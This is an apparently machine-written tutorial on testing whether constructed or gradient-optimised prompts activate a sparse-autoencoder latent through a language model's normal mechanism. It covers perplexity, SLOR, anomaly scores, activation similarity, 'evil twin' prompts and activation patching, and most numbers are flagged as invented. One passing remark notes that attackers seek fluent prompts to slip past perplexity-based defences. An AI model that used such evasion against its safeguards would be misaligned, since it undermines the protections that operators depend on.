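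Familiar wording can also put a concept in an unfamiliar context. In a sentence about a cat that chairs a budget meeting, most words are easy to predict, but the model's training data probably contains few cats in that role. Conversely, natural text can be hard to predict. A vet might write "DSH, MN, 4 y, FeLV neg" about a neutered male shorthair without feline leukaemia, and a model trained on few veterinary records may assign that note a very low probability.

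*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found a similar problem with whole datasets. A summarisation model trained on one collection of news articles gave lower perplexities on a different collection than on the one it was trained on. The paper measured the perplexity of the output text rather than the input, so the result is only roughly comparable, but it shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee familiar material.

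Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no single threshold can work. They write the probability of a string $s$ as

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ is the message that someone wants to convey and $g$ records whether the wording follows the grammar. A string can be improbable because the wording is wrong or because few people want to say such a thing. GPT-2, for example, finds the grammatical "The moons emerge" more surprising than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu and colleagues therefore defend comparisons between strings with nearly the same message, and they tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

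### A control phrase for "feline entity"

"Feline entity" would probably score badly as a bare phrase, as would most two-word texts. If the prompt begins with the usual start marker, the score for "feline" reflects how often documents open with that word, and almost any specific word is unlikely there. We can't tell from the score whether the topic is rare, the wording is odd or context is missing.

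A control phrase avoids this problem. It should be as rare as "feline entity" and built the same way, but have nothing to do with cats. "Bovine entity" is a candidate. Suppose latent 4414 reaches 35 on "feline entity" (all values here are invented). If it reaches 0 on "bovine entity", the odd construction alone can't explain the response. If it reaches 20, the construction may explain much of the response, or the latent may respond to other animals. A third phrase without an animal, such as "saline entity", would help distinguish these two explanations.

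To match the phrases for rarity, one can compare their probabilities after the same opening, such as "The report mentioned a". It also helps to separate rare words from a rare combination, which is the purpose of the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR):

$$\text{SLOR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})}{q(w_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $p$ is the probability that the language model gives word $w_i$ after the preceding words, and $q$ is how common the word is overall. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses SLOR to control for word frequency and length. It estimates frequencies from Wikipedia because GPT-2's training data isn't public. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) applies the formula to a phrase that follows a given opening, which is the version needed here.

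SLOR isn't enough by itself, as some invented values show.

| Phrase | Log-probability after the opening | Sum of log word frequencies | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| feline entity | −20 | −23 | 1.5 |
| bovine entity | −21 | −24 | 1.5 |
| small entity | −15 | −18 | 1.5 |

All three phrases have the same SLOR, but "small entity" is about 150 times as probable as "feline entity", so it would make a poor control. The phrases should match on both SLOR and probability.

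### Activations above the natural range

The activation itself is another clue that is easy to compute. Cardoso and colleagues divide a prompt's activation by the highest activation in a dataset and call the result the activation ratio. Dividing makes latents comparable across layers, since those in later layers of Gemma 2 2B tend to have much higher maximums. They use the ratio to measure how well a search worked, but a ratio well above 1 also suggests that the prompt is unnatural. If natural text in the dataset never takes latent 4414 above 40 and a prompt takes it to 52, the ratio is 1.3, and the prompt has put the model in a state that doesn't occur in the dataset.

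The ratio depends on how much text the researcher searched, since a larger dataset may contain a stronger example. A ratio of 1.1 from a small sample is therefore not a concern. Cardoso and colleagues also report a rank among the 15 strongest distinct examples, which shows whether a single unusual passage set the maximum.

A normal ratio is only weak evidence that an input uses the usual mechanism. If "feline entity" activates the latent at 35, the ratio is 0.88 whether or not the phrase used that mechanism. Looking at activation and cross-entropy together helps, because the combination can be unusual even when each number is normal on its own. Thompson and colleagues did this for the "for example" neuron by plotting EPO's prompts alongside the 64 strongest examples from the Pile and drawing a rough line around the region that natural text occupies.

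### Reconstruction error and unexpected latents

A large reconstruction error can be a sign that the model's activations are unlike those on ordinary text, and so can a large number of active latents. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two signs in an "energy score":

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

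In the first term, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations $x$, and $s$ is the median error on its training data. In the second, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $p_i$ is how often that latent is active in the training data, so rare latents add more.

They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on simple stories without typos, so any typo was new to it. They then misspelled 20% or 80% of the words and measured how well three scores distinguished these texts from clean ones. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty and is related to cross-entropy. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activations are from typical ones.

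| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Entropy barely detected the milder damage, while both internal measures detected much of it. With 20% of words misspelled, no two scores correlated more strongly than 0.09. The low correlations are a reason to use more than one score on a mildly odd phrase, though they could also come from noise in the scores.

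The energy score measures unfamiliarity, whatever its source. It averaged 528 on the stories, 569 on the same stories with half the words misspelled, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare. Shakespeare's plays were unfamiliar to this model, but they are not artificial. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more varied text, and its scores for clean and misspelled stories overlapped more. Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs trained with one type of sparsity penalty. Gemma's SAEs work differently, so the score would need to be tested again on them.

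Latent 4414 activates on 0.171% of tokens, so its weight in the second term is about 6.4, and an activation of 35 would add about 220 to the score. The phrase would then look strange partly because it is about a cat. To avoid this, a researcher can leave the target latent out of the sum, or compare the phrase with natural sentences about cats instead of with all text.

Reconstruction error may also come from the SAE rather than the input. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on English educational web pages. It explained 71.9% of the variance in activations on similar text, 57.1% on chemistry and 45.5% on Russian. They then trained a small extra SAE to predict what the first one had missed in Russian, and together the two explained 72.5%. Qwen itself hadn't changed, so much of the original error came from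 gaps in the first SAE's dictionary. The number of active latents was no more reliable. It averaged 50 on general text and 47 on chemistry, although the SAE reconstructed chemistry much worse.

SAE reconstructions have a large error even on ordinary text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The error on "feline entity" is therefore informative only when compared with the errors on natural phrases of the same length and subject.

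### Distance from natural activations

The Mahalanobis distance needs no SAE. The researcher collects activations from natural text and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely they spread in each direction and how they vary together. The squared distance of a new vector $z$ is

$$d^2(z) = (z - \mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z - \mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance makes a shift count for more in directions where natural activations vary little. Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two vary independently. A shift of 3 adds 1 to $d^2$ in the first direction and 9 in the second.

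*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that the common practice of averaging a text's activations before measuring the distance can miss very unusual tokens, because two texts can have the same average even if only one contains such tokens. For "feline entity", it's better to measure each token separately and compare it with natural tokens in similar positions. Position matters because massive activations would make the first token of even an ordinary sentence look abnormal beside tokens from the middle of a paragraph.

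The distance also depends on the reference text. Any rare phrase will look distant when compared with sentences about cats. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a relative version that subtracts the input's distance to a broad collection of text, so that general rarity counts for less. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fits a separate mean and covariance for each layer. It also counts the SAE latents that activate on a test input but never did on the reference data. This count has a practical advantage over a distance because the researcher can look up the unexpected latents. If one of them responds to crossword clues, for example, the researcher has a specific explanation to test.

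A small distance doesn't rule out an artefact. The formula treats natural activations as one cluster, but they may form several, and a point in the empty space between them can still be close to the overall mean. An input may also produce a normal vector in layer 24 through abnormal computations in earlier layers.

### Whether fluency matters

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that prompts need to be fluent when a search targets a latent, mainly because choosing a target inside the model already fixes the mechanism. They add that people who attack models want fluency partly because some defences reject high-perplexity text, and latents have no such defence. A fluency penalty could still help by steering the search away from dead ends or by making prompts easier to interpret.

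They found no sign of the first benefit, since stronger penalties led to lower activations. They tested for the second by having people rate prompts for 60 latents. Fifty of the latents came from the last three layers, with a bias towards ones that were difficult for GCG, and the other ten had prompts with an activation ratio above 1. Three raters, one of whom co-wrote the paper, saw three prompts per latent in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT. A score of 1 meant no discernible pattern, 3 meant a pattern that was understandable only with the context, and 5 meant an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples.

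Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.650, just short of the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The correlation of 0.645 between activation and legibility comes from GCG without a penalty, and adding the penalty brought no significant improvement. ADAPT got higher ratings, but it differs from GCG in both its search method and its growing fluency penalty, so the ratings don't show whether fluency helped.

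The correlation is good evidence that strong activations tend to come with recognisable patterns. The result for the penalty is less convincing, because a weight of 1 is small for late layers. On a latent that reaches 40, cutting the cross-entropy from 9 to 5 would improve the search objective only as much as 4 more units of activation, so the penalised prompts may not have been much more fluent than the others. The test shows that a mild penalty made little difference to readers, but it doesn't show what a strong one would do.

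The ratings can't support Cardoso and colleagues' further conclusion that the search recovers meaningful patterns "rather than exploiting artifacts", because the raters saw only the text and not how the model processed it. Anyone would recognise the word "example" at the end of the garbled prompt for the "for example" neuron, but that doesn't explain why the prompt activates the neuron more strongly than a fluent "so for example" does.

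Thompson and colleagues themselves warn that the strongest prompts can mislead when they don't represent how a feature typically functions. Graham and colleagues still make fluent text part of the task in their benchmark. Whether a prompt needs to be fluent depends partly on its purpose. Gibberish is fine for suggesting that a latent has something to do with cats, because the researcher can then test the idea on ordinary sentences. For a claim about how the model normally detects cats, fluency removes one possible problem, but a fluent prompt can still activate the latent through an unusual path. To check for this, the researcher has to compare the components that respond to the prompt with those that respond to natural text.

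## Comparing the model's processing of constructed and natural inputs

If "feline entity" activates latent 4414 through the usual mechanism, it should also activate many of the same components in earlier layers as ordinary text about cats does. Geirhos and colleagues, who also built the fooling circuit, based a check for image classifiers on this idea. With a few changes, the check also applies to language models.

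### The procedure

For latent 4414, the check compares natural passages about cats, natural passages about other things, and constructed phrases such as "feline entity".

1. Run the model on every input and record the activations at each layer, up to the layer of the latent. A passage has separate activations for each token, so record them at the word for the animal, or at a comparable noun in the passages without cats.
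2. At each layer, measure how similar the activations are for pairs of inputs, and average the results. Call the average $s_w$ for two natural passages about cats, $s_b$ for a passage about cats and a passage about something else, and $s_c$ for a constructed phrase and a natural passage about cats.
3. Put $s_c$ on a scale set by the other two averages:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_c - s_b}{s_w - s_b}$$

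A score of 0 means the phrase resembles natural text about cats no more than text about other things does. A score of 1 means it resembles natural text about cats as much as two natural passages about cats resemble each other.

In an invented example, $s_c$ is 0.36 at layer 10, $s_b$ is 0.30 and $s_w$ is 0.60. The score is (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.2. Passages unrelated to cats already reach 0.30, so "feline entity" covers only a fifth of the distance from there to 0.60, even though 0.36 is more than half of 0.60.

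Geirhos and colleagues measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all the units in a layer by activation for each of two inputs and compares the rankings. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation led to the same conclusions in their image classifier. The choice may matter more in a language model, because a few massive activations could dominate cosine similarity or Pearson correlation and make all texts look alike. Spearman's correlation limits the influence of any single dimension because it uses only ranks.

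The formula becomes unreliable when $s_w$ and $s_b$ are nearly equal, because it divides by almost zero. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the two differed by less than 0.01. In a language model, the two may be nearly equal in layers that don't yet distinguish cats from anything else.

It also helps to know how much the score varies among natural passages. Their average is 1 by definition, but a single passage may score much lower. We can measure this variation by leaving out one natural passage at a time and scoring it as if it were constructed. A score of 0.6 for "feline entity" is unremarkable if a third of the natural passages score below 0.6, but unusual if none of them do.

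Researchers also have to decide which activations to record. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which it passes on to the next layer. The totals for two inputs may therefore be similar at layer 20 just because they were similar at layer 10. Comparing the neurons inside each layer gives a better idea of what that layer contributed.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two inputs share a processing path, the set of components through which an input activates the latent. The correlation covers every neuron in the layer, including those that don't affect the latent. Two inputs could match on the 50 neurons that matter and differ on thousands of others, or differ on those 50 and match on the rest. A researcher can reduce this problem by giving more weight to neurons for which the latent has a large gradient, but must change those neurons' activations to find out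 whether the latent depends on them.

### Synthetic images in Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on an unmodified Inception-V1. They chose units in the last layer as targets for gradient search because each stands for one class of image, so what it responds to is already known. They picked ten classes at random, produced ten synthetic images for each, and compared them with photographs that the network had classified correctly. They compared only a sample of the possible pairs because they estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would alone take about 1,800 years.

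Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images resembled photographs of their own class about as little as photographs of other classes did, with scores close to 0 on the scale above. The similarity increased only in the last third.

Differences in the earliest layers would be harmless, because a synthetic cat may have different colours and edges from a photographed one. But the low scores continued into layers that, according to earlier work by Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects and to complex concepts. If a synthetic image captures the features the network uses to recognise a cat, it should activate these layers much as photographs of cats do. The rise near the end is limited evidence that the network processes both kinds of image alike. The search directly raises the activation of a unit in the last layer, so the layers just before it have to produce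 whatever activates that unit. Geirhos and colleagues also note that similar activations in late layers may result from different paths through the network.

A score of 1 may be too strict a standard, though. Photographs of aeroplanes share a sky as well as wings, and the shared sky raises $s_w$. A synthetic image that leaves out the sky because the unit doesn't need it will score lower, even though the method is meant to leave out such cues. The missing sky can explain a score of 0.6 more easily than a score near 0, because the wings alone should produce some similarity.

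An anonymous reviewer asked whether the network processed synthetic images differently from photographs only because those images were unlike the training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with photographs from other datasets, including NINCO, which contains no classes from the training data. If unfamiliarity were enough to disrupt the processing, two NINCO photographs of the same class should have produced very different activations. But their activations were much more similar than those of a synthetic image and a photograph, except in the last few layers.

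Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, but extreme unfamiliarity still might. NINCO consists of photographs, and an image that began as random noise may be far stranger than any of them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible and that other networks may behave differently.

### What a pass leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a synthetic image. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds to the grass. If gradient search produces a realistic cow on grass, the image will pass the check because the network processes it like a photograph. The researcher may still wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

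The same could happen with latent 4414. If the latent responds to pet vocabulary, a search might produce "purring in my lap, my cat". Every layer would process this much like ordinary text about pets, so the prompt would pass the check, but it wouldn't show whether the latent responds to the animal or to the cues. The check can detect an artefact but not a wrong interpretation of a normal response.

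Failing the check isn't conclusive for a cue-stripped input either. A researcher who removes mentions of a lap and purring expects the components that respond to those cues to be inactive. If the natural passages are all about beloved pets, "feline entity" will get a low score partly because the cue-stripping worked. The comparison should therefore include natural passages that lack the same cues.

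### Human and machine prompts in OPT

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, provided early evidence from language models. They studied OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two small models from Meta, on the task of completing facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. They compared three types of prompt:

- Human prompts are ordinary phrases that follow the name of the place, such as "belongs to the continent of".
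- Discrete machine prompts consist of real tokens chosen by a gradient search, such as "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough".
- Continuous machine prompts are sequences of optimised vectors that don't correspond to any tokens.

The machine prompts were five tokens or vectors long, to match the average human prompt. The table shows the percentage of facts that each model completed correctly and the perplexity of the prompts. Kervadec and colleagues did not compute perplexity for the continuous prompts, which contain no tokens to score.

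| Model | Prompt type | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | Human | 29.5 | 600 |
| OPT-350m | Discrete machine | 43.4 | 40,900 |
| OPT-350m | Continuous machine | 54.9 | not computed |
| OPT-1.3b | Human | 28.8 | 400 |
| OPT-1.3b | Discrete machine | 46.1 | 30,300 |
| OPT-1.3b | Continuous machine | 58.0 | not computed |

The strange prompts worked better than the normal ones. Their success also depended on something the models had learned. When Kervadec and colleagues optimised discrete prompts for untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, accuracy was almost always 0%.

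To compare the processing, they looked at the neurons inside each layer. A neuron counted as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the places (or other subjects) inserted into it. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active neurons for two prompts, the overlap is

$$100 \times \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, if two prompts activate 300 neurons each and share 100 of them, they activate 500 different neurons in total and the overlap is 20. The average overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. A simple classifier could also use the neurons of any single layer to distinguish any two types, even on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

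The overlap between types tended to be higher in the larger model. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that human and machine prompts may converge as models grow, but two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend.

In their most relevant result for latent 4414, pairs of human prompts that shared more active neurons also agreed more often in their answers, with correlations of 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.60 in the larger one. For pairs of one human prompt and one discrete machine prompt, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.13. So when a strange prompt and a normal one produce the same answer, that is very weak evidence that they use the same neurons. The same may be true when they produce the same activation in a latent.

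The low overlaps are harder to interpret because Kervadec and colleagues compared only prompts for the same task, so their data have no counterpart to $s_b$. An overlap of 26 would be a sign of shared processing if human prompts for unrelated tasks overlapped by 10, but almost no evidence of it if they overlapped by 25.

The high overlaps within each type may also be partly due to similar wording. Within every type, prompts with more similar embeddings shared more neurons (correlations of 0.65 to 0.89), and the human prompts for each task are paraphrases of one another. The published pseudocode also compares each prompt with itself. Unless a later step excluded these self-comparisons, about one in six comparisons among the human prompts would be a perfect match.

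Kervadec and colleagues also investigated what the distinctive neurons do. Those typical of human prompts responded mostly to well-formed words, while those typical of discrete machine prompts in the smaller model responded to many programming terms and symbols. But the neurons that met the criteria (14 and 4 in the smaller model, 6 and 4 in the larger one) are too few to support their suggestion that only natural prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit".

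### Scrambled text that models can read

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion about strange text. They shuffled the words of a sentence, inserted exclamation marks, and used a gradient search to swap tokens until two language models could translate the string back into the original sentence. They then gave these strings to other models, followed by a question in normal English.

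The strings came from 100 simple maths problems and a set of short statements about companies and people invented so that models couldn't answer from memory. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that weren't used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

| Version of the text | Invented facts (%) | Maths problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54 | 27 |
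| After the search | 80 | 54 |

After the search, Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model that contains latent 4414, scored 65% on the invented facts and 41% on the maths problems, compared with 98% and 97% on the originals. It had recovered much of the content, but not all of it.

Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time from the scrambled maths problems and measured the change in Llama 3 8B's final layer. Removing tokens that also occur in the original problem generally caused a larger change. They conclude that models filter out the noise and use the meaningful words.

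This is good evidence that a string can look like gibberish and still have a meaning for the model. But the search started from the original words and kept many of them, and when Duan and colleagues excluded those words, the results were much worse. Their strings are therefore closer to a noisy copy of "my cat" than to "feline entity", which replaces the usual word. The search also kept strings that models could translate, so we would expect them to be meaningful. A search that targets a latent doesn't require its strings to be translatable.

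Duan and colleagues also compared activations on the scrambled and original texts at every layer. In the three examples they show, the activations became more similar as the model processed the question, especially at the words related to the content. They take this to mean that the model uses the question to work out how the scrambled words fit together.

But the question was the same in both cases, and it can't change the activations at the words before it, so the increase in similarity must come from the question's tokens. Identical tokens would make the activations more similar even after two unrelated texts. Asking the same question after an unrelated text would supply the missing $s_b$ and show how much of the increase is due to the question alone.

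### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, use the term "evil twin" for a garbled prompt that has nearly the same effect on a model's output as a natural one. They measure the difference between a natural prompt $p^*$ and another prompt $p$ by

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big]$$

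where $y$ is a text that the model writes in response to $p^*$. The difference is 0 if both prompts make every text equally probable, and it grows as $p$ makes the responses to $p^*$ less probable.

For "Describe the star formation process", a search found a garbled prompt ending in "of stars efect" with a difference of 4.4. GPT-4 read the same 100 responses the search had used and suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a difference of 16.3, making it a less close match by this measure.

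Many twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins built on Vicuna, an open chat model, tried them on other models, and had GPT-4 rate the responses. GPT-4 gave its top rating to 75% of the responses from Gemini Pro, 62% of those from GPT-4 itself and 36% of those from Claude 3 Haiku. The twins therefore don't depend entirely on the quirks of one model, though models trained on similar data may share some quirks.

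Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what the tokens in such machine-generated prompts do. For Pythia-6.9B, they built 208 ten-token prompts that each made the model produce exactly the same continuation as a natural passage. One prompt contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among various fragments and ends in "they". The model continues it with "attack the body's own tissues", which makes sense if the fragments are ignored.

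They found four roles for the tokens:

- The last token has the largest effect and usually leads naturally into the continuation.
- Some tokens do nothing. The researchers could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation, and these prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average.
- Key tokens can be replaced only by a few others, often with related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".
- Filler tokens have to be there, but many unrelated tokens would do just as well.

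The results for natural passages were much the same. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove an average of 61% of a passage's tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. They conclude that machine prompts exploit the way language models process text in general. However, the passages averaged 39 tokens, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those for ten-token prompts.

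Melamed and colleagues got a somewhat different result when they replaced single tokens. The output generally changed more for machine prompts than for natural ones, which suggests that most of the garbled tokens affect the output. But they used the same "unknown" token for every replacement, and that token is itself unusual. Rakotonirina and colleagues first removed the tokens that did nothing, then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. Most replacements changed the continuation considerably, but some left it intact. The two results differ more on how many tokens matter than on whether strange tokens can matter.

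### How far the findings conflict

The results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Kervadec and colleagues measured which neurons a prompt activates in OPT, while the work on evil twins examined what the model writes and which tokens affect it. A model could extract "autoimmune" from a garbled prompt, write the expected continuation, and still use many neurons that a normal sentence would leave inactive. Kervadec and both coauthors on the OPT study also worked on *Evil twins are not that evil*, where they cite their earlier finding about distinct pathways without withdrawing it.

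The papers disagree about what the differences mean. The OPT study suggests that models have developed separate pathways for unnatural input, whereas the later papers suggest that strange and normal prompts depend on the same general ability to pick out informative words. The evidence for the second view is stronger about meaning, because it covers more models and more kinds of test. It provides much less information about mechanism, because continuations and answers can't show which neurons the model used to process a prompt, and the layer-by-layer comparison by Duan and colleagues is confounded by the shared question.

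This research has therefore included models newer than OPT, but mostly in tests of behaviour. The most recent, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, date from 2024, so their results are a fair guide to Gemma 2 2B but a less reliable one to the models of 2026.

A recognisable word such as "kitty" in a garbled prompt is therefore not enough to establish which neurons produced latent 4414's activation. The check can help identify them, but only if the natural passages are a fair comparison.

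### Choosing natural text for a fair comparison

A constructed phrase differs from an average web page in many ways that have nothing to do with being artificial. It may be shorter, drier and full of rare words. Early layers process individual tokens and their close neighbours, so we should expect some difference there even if later layers process the phrase normally. The OPT study matched its prompts for length, but the perplexity of the discrete machine prompts was about 70 times that of the human ones, so some of the low overlap may reflect how the models handle any rare string.

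The natural passages should therefore resemble the constructed phrase in everything except being constructed:

- **Length:** The animal word should have about as many tokens before it. If the phrase appears in "The report mentioned a feline entity", passages in which the cat first appears after three paragraphs are a poor match.
- **Register:** As with cross-entropy, veterinary notes and zoological reports are a better match than blog posts about pets.
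- **Rarity:** The passages should have similar cross-entropies under Gemma 2 2B, both on average and at the animal word.

The natural passages without cats need the same matching. If they were all chatty blog posts, $s_b$ would be low because of their style, and any dry phrase would seem to have something in common with the passages about cats.

Varying the word for the animal across the natural passages also helps. If every passage contains "cat", $s_w$ will be high in the early layers simply because the token is the same, and "feline" will score low because it is a different word. Mixing "cat", "kitten", "tabby" and "feline" avoids this.

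The choice of passages can change the result considerably, as these invented values for one layer show.

| Natural passages | $s_c$ | $s_b$ | $s_w$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Matched notes and reports | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.6 |

Both rows use the same phrase and model. In the first row, "feline entity" seems to have little in common with natural text about cats. In the second, much of the gap disappears, so length, register or rarity largely caused the original low score. If the score had stayed at 0.2, these properties would have been a poor explanation, and an artefact would have become more likely.

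"Bovine entity" is useful here too. If it resembles the matched cat passages as closely as "feline entity" does, the similarity comes from the form of the phrase, not the animal.

Gibberish is harder to match, because little natural text is as improbable as the most extreme prompts from a gradient search. Badly scanned documents and lists of search keywords may come close. If they don't, a researcher can take natural passages about cats and shuffle their words, or replace some at random, until the cross-entropy matches that of the gradient-built prompt. These passages are no longer natural, but nobody has optimised them to activate the latent. If they score as low as the gradient-built prompt, damage of any kind may explain the low score. If they score much higher, the cause is probably something specific to the search.

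Scores from several layers are more informative than a score from one layer. Suppose two prompts that both activate latent 4414 have these invented scores when compared with suitable passages.

| Layer | "Feline entity" | Gradient-built prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The model processes "feline entity" differently from natural text about cats at first, but the processing becomes similar well before the latent's layer, as one would expect from an uncommon synonym. The gradient-built prompt resembles natural text only at the layer where the search pushed the activation up, much like the synthetic images in Inception-V1. The latent's activation on this prompt is more likely to be an artefact, and layers 21 to 24 are a good place to look for the cause.

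A low score might also mean that the researcher chose the wrong kind of natural text. If "feline entity" works as a crossword clue, it may score 0.2 against veterinary notes but 0.8 against real crossword clues for "cat". The higher score would suggest a second genuine trigger rather than an artefact.

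## Testing the cause by changing activations

Similar activations don't show which components latent 4414 depends on. To find out, a researcher has to change the components' activations and measure the effect on the latent.

### Copying activations between two prompts

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which uses a clean prompt that has the property of interest and a corrupted prompt that lacks it. For latent 4414, these could be "The report mentioned a feline entity" and "The report mentioned a canine entity".

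1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the latent's value.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored one, and record the latent's value again. Repeat this for each component.

The components are usually attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons that process each token separately. The prompts need the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart. For each component, the restoration score is

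$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

In an invented example, the latent's value is 35 on the clean prompt, −5 on the corrupted one and 15 after the patch. The score is (15 + 5) / (35 + 5) = 0.5, so patching this component restores half of the difference. A negative score would mean the patch lowers the latent below its value on the corrupted prompt. The components' scores needn't add up to 1, because patching an early component also changes what later ones do.

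A value of −5 is possible only if the researcher reads the latent before the SAE sets low values to zero. Zhang and Nanda had a similar problem with probabilities. In one of their tasks, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Two attention heads are known to make the right answer less likely. When Zhang and Nanda measured its probability, they missed one of these heads, because the corruption had already lowered the probability to 0.03 and it could fall little further. They found both heads when they measured the difference between the two names' scores, which has no lower limit. A latent that is already at zero would hide the components that suppress it in the same way.

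Patching finds only the components whose output differs between the two prompts. A head that recognises animals in general responds the same way to "feline" and "canine", so its score will be near 0 even if the latent depends on it. Replacing "feline" with "saline" would reveal that head. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends trying a range of corrupted prompts for this reason.

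Reading the latent at "entity" also helps, since the odd combination can affect it there. The token "entity" is the same in both prompts, so any difference in the latent there must have come from the animal word through an attention head.

### Whether the same components restore the latent

The natural pair for comparison could be "The clinic admitted a feline patient" and "The clinic admitted a canine patient", if sentences like these occur in real veterinary notes. This pair keeps the length and the animal word, so a difference in the scores probably comes from the odd noun or the setting. Pairs with "cat" and "dog" are a harder test, because components that only recognise the token "feline" would match in the first comparison even if the model doesn't use them when a text describes cats in other words.

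To corrupt a gradient-built prompt, the researcher can replace a recognisable cat word with a dog word or, if there is no cat word, replace the token that most affects the latent's activation. The results might look like this (all scores invented).

| Component | Natural pairs | "Feline entity" | Gradient-built prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 6 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| An attention head in layer 9 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
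| MLP layer 12 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| An attention head in layer 21 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

The phrase "feline entity" depends on mostly the same components as natural text, but relies slightly more on an early layer, as expected for an uncommon word. Most of the gradient-built prompt's effect comes from an attention head that hardly matters in natural text.

Real lists are longer and messier, so comparing them requires a rule for which components count. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the average. One can then measure the overlap between two lists, as the OPT study did for neurons. If the natural list has eight components and the "feline entity" list has seven, and they share five, then five of the ten distinct components are on both lists, an overlap of 50%.

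An overlap of 50% counts as agreement if lists from different natural pairs overlap by 45% to 70%, but not if they always overlap by more than 80%. Another latent, such as one for birds, could provide a lower baseline when tested with "avian patient" and "canine patient". If the bird latent's list also overlaps with the cat list by 50%, the shared components probably handle any animal word.

A cutoff can also drop important components. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy the right name into the answer when they corrupted the second "John" in their sentences, but almost every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. So every pair should use the same kind of swap. The researcher should also average over many pairs (Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts for this task) and correlate the scores as well as compare the lists.

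### Disabling the components found on natural text

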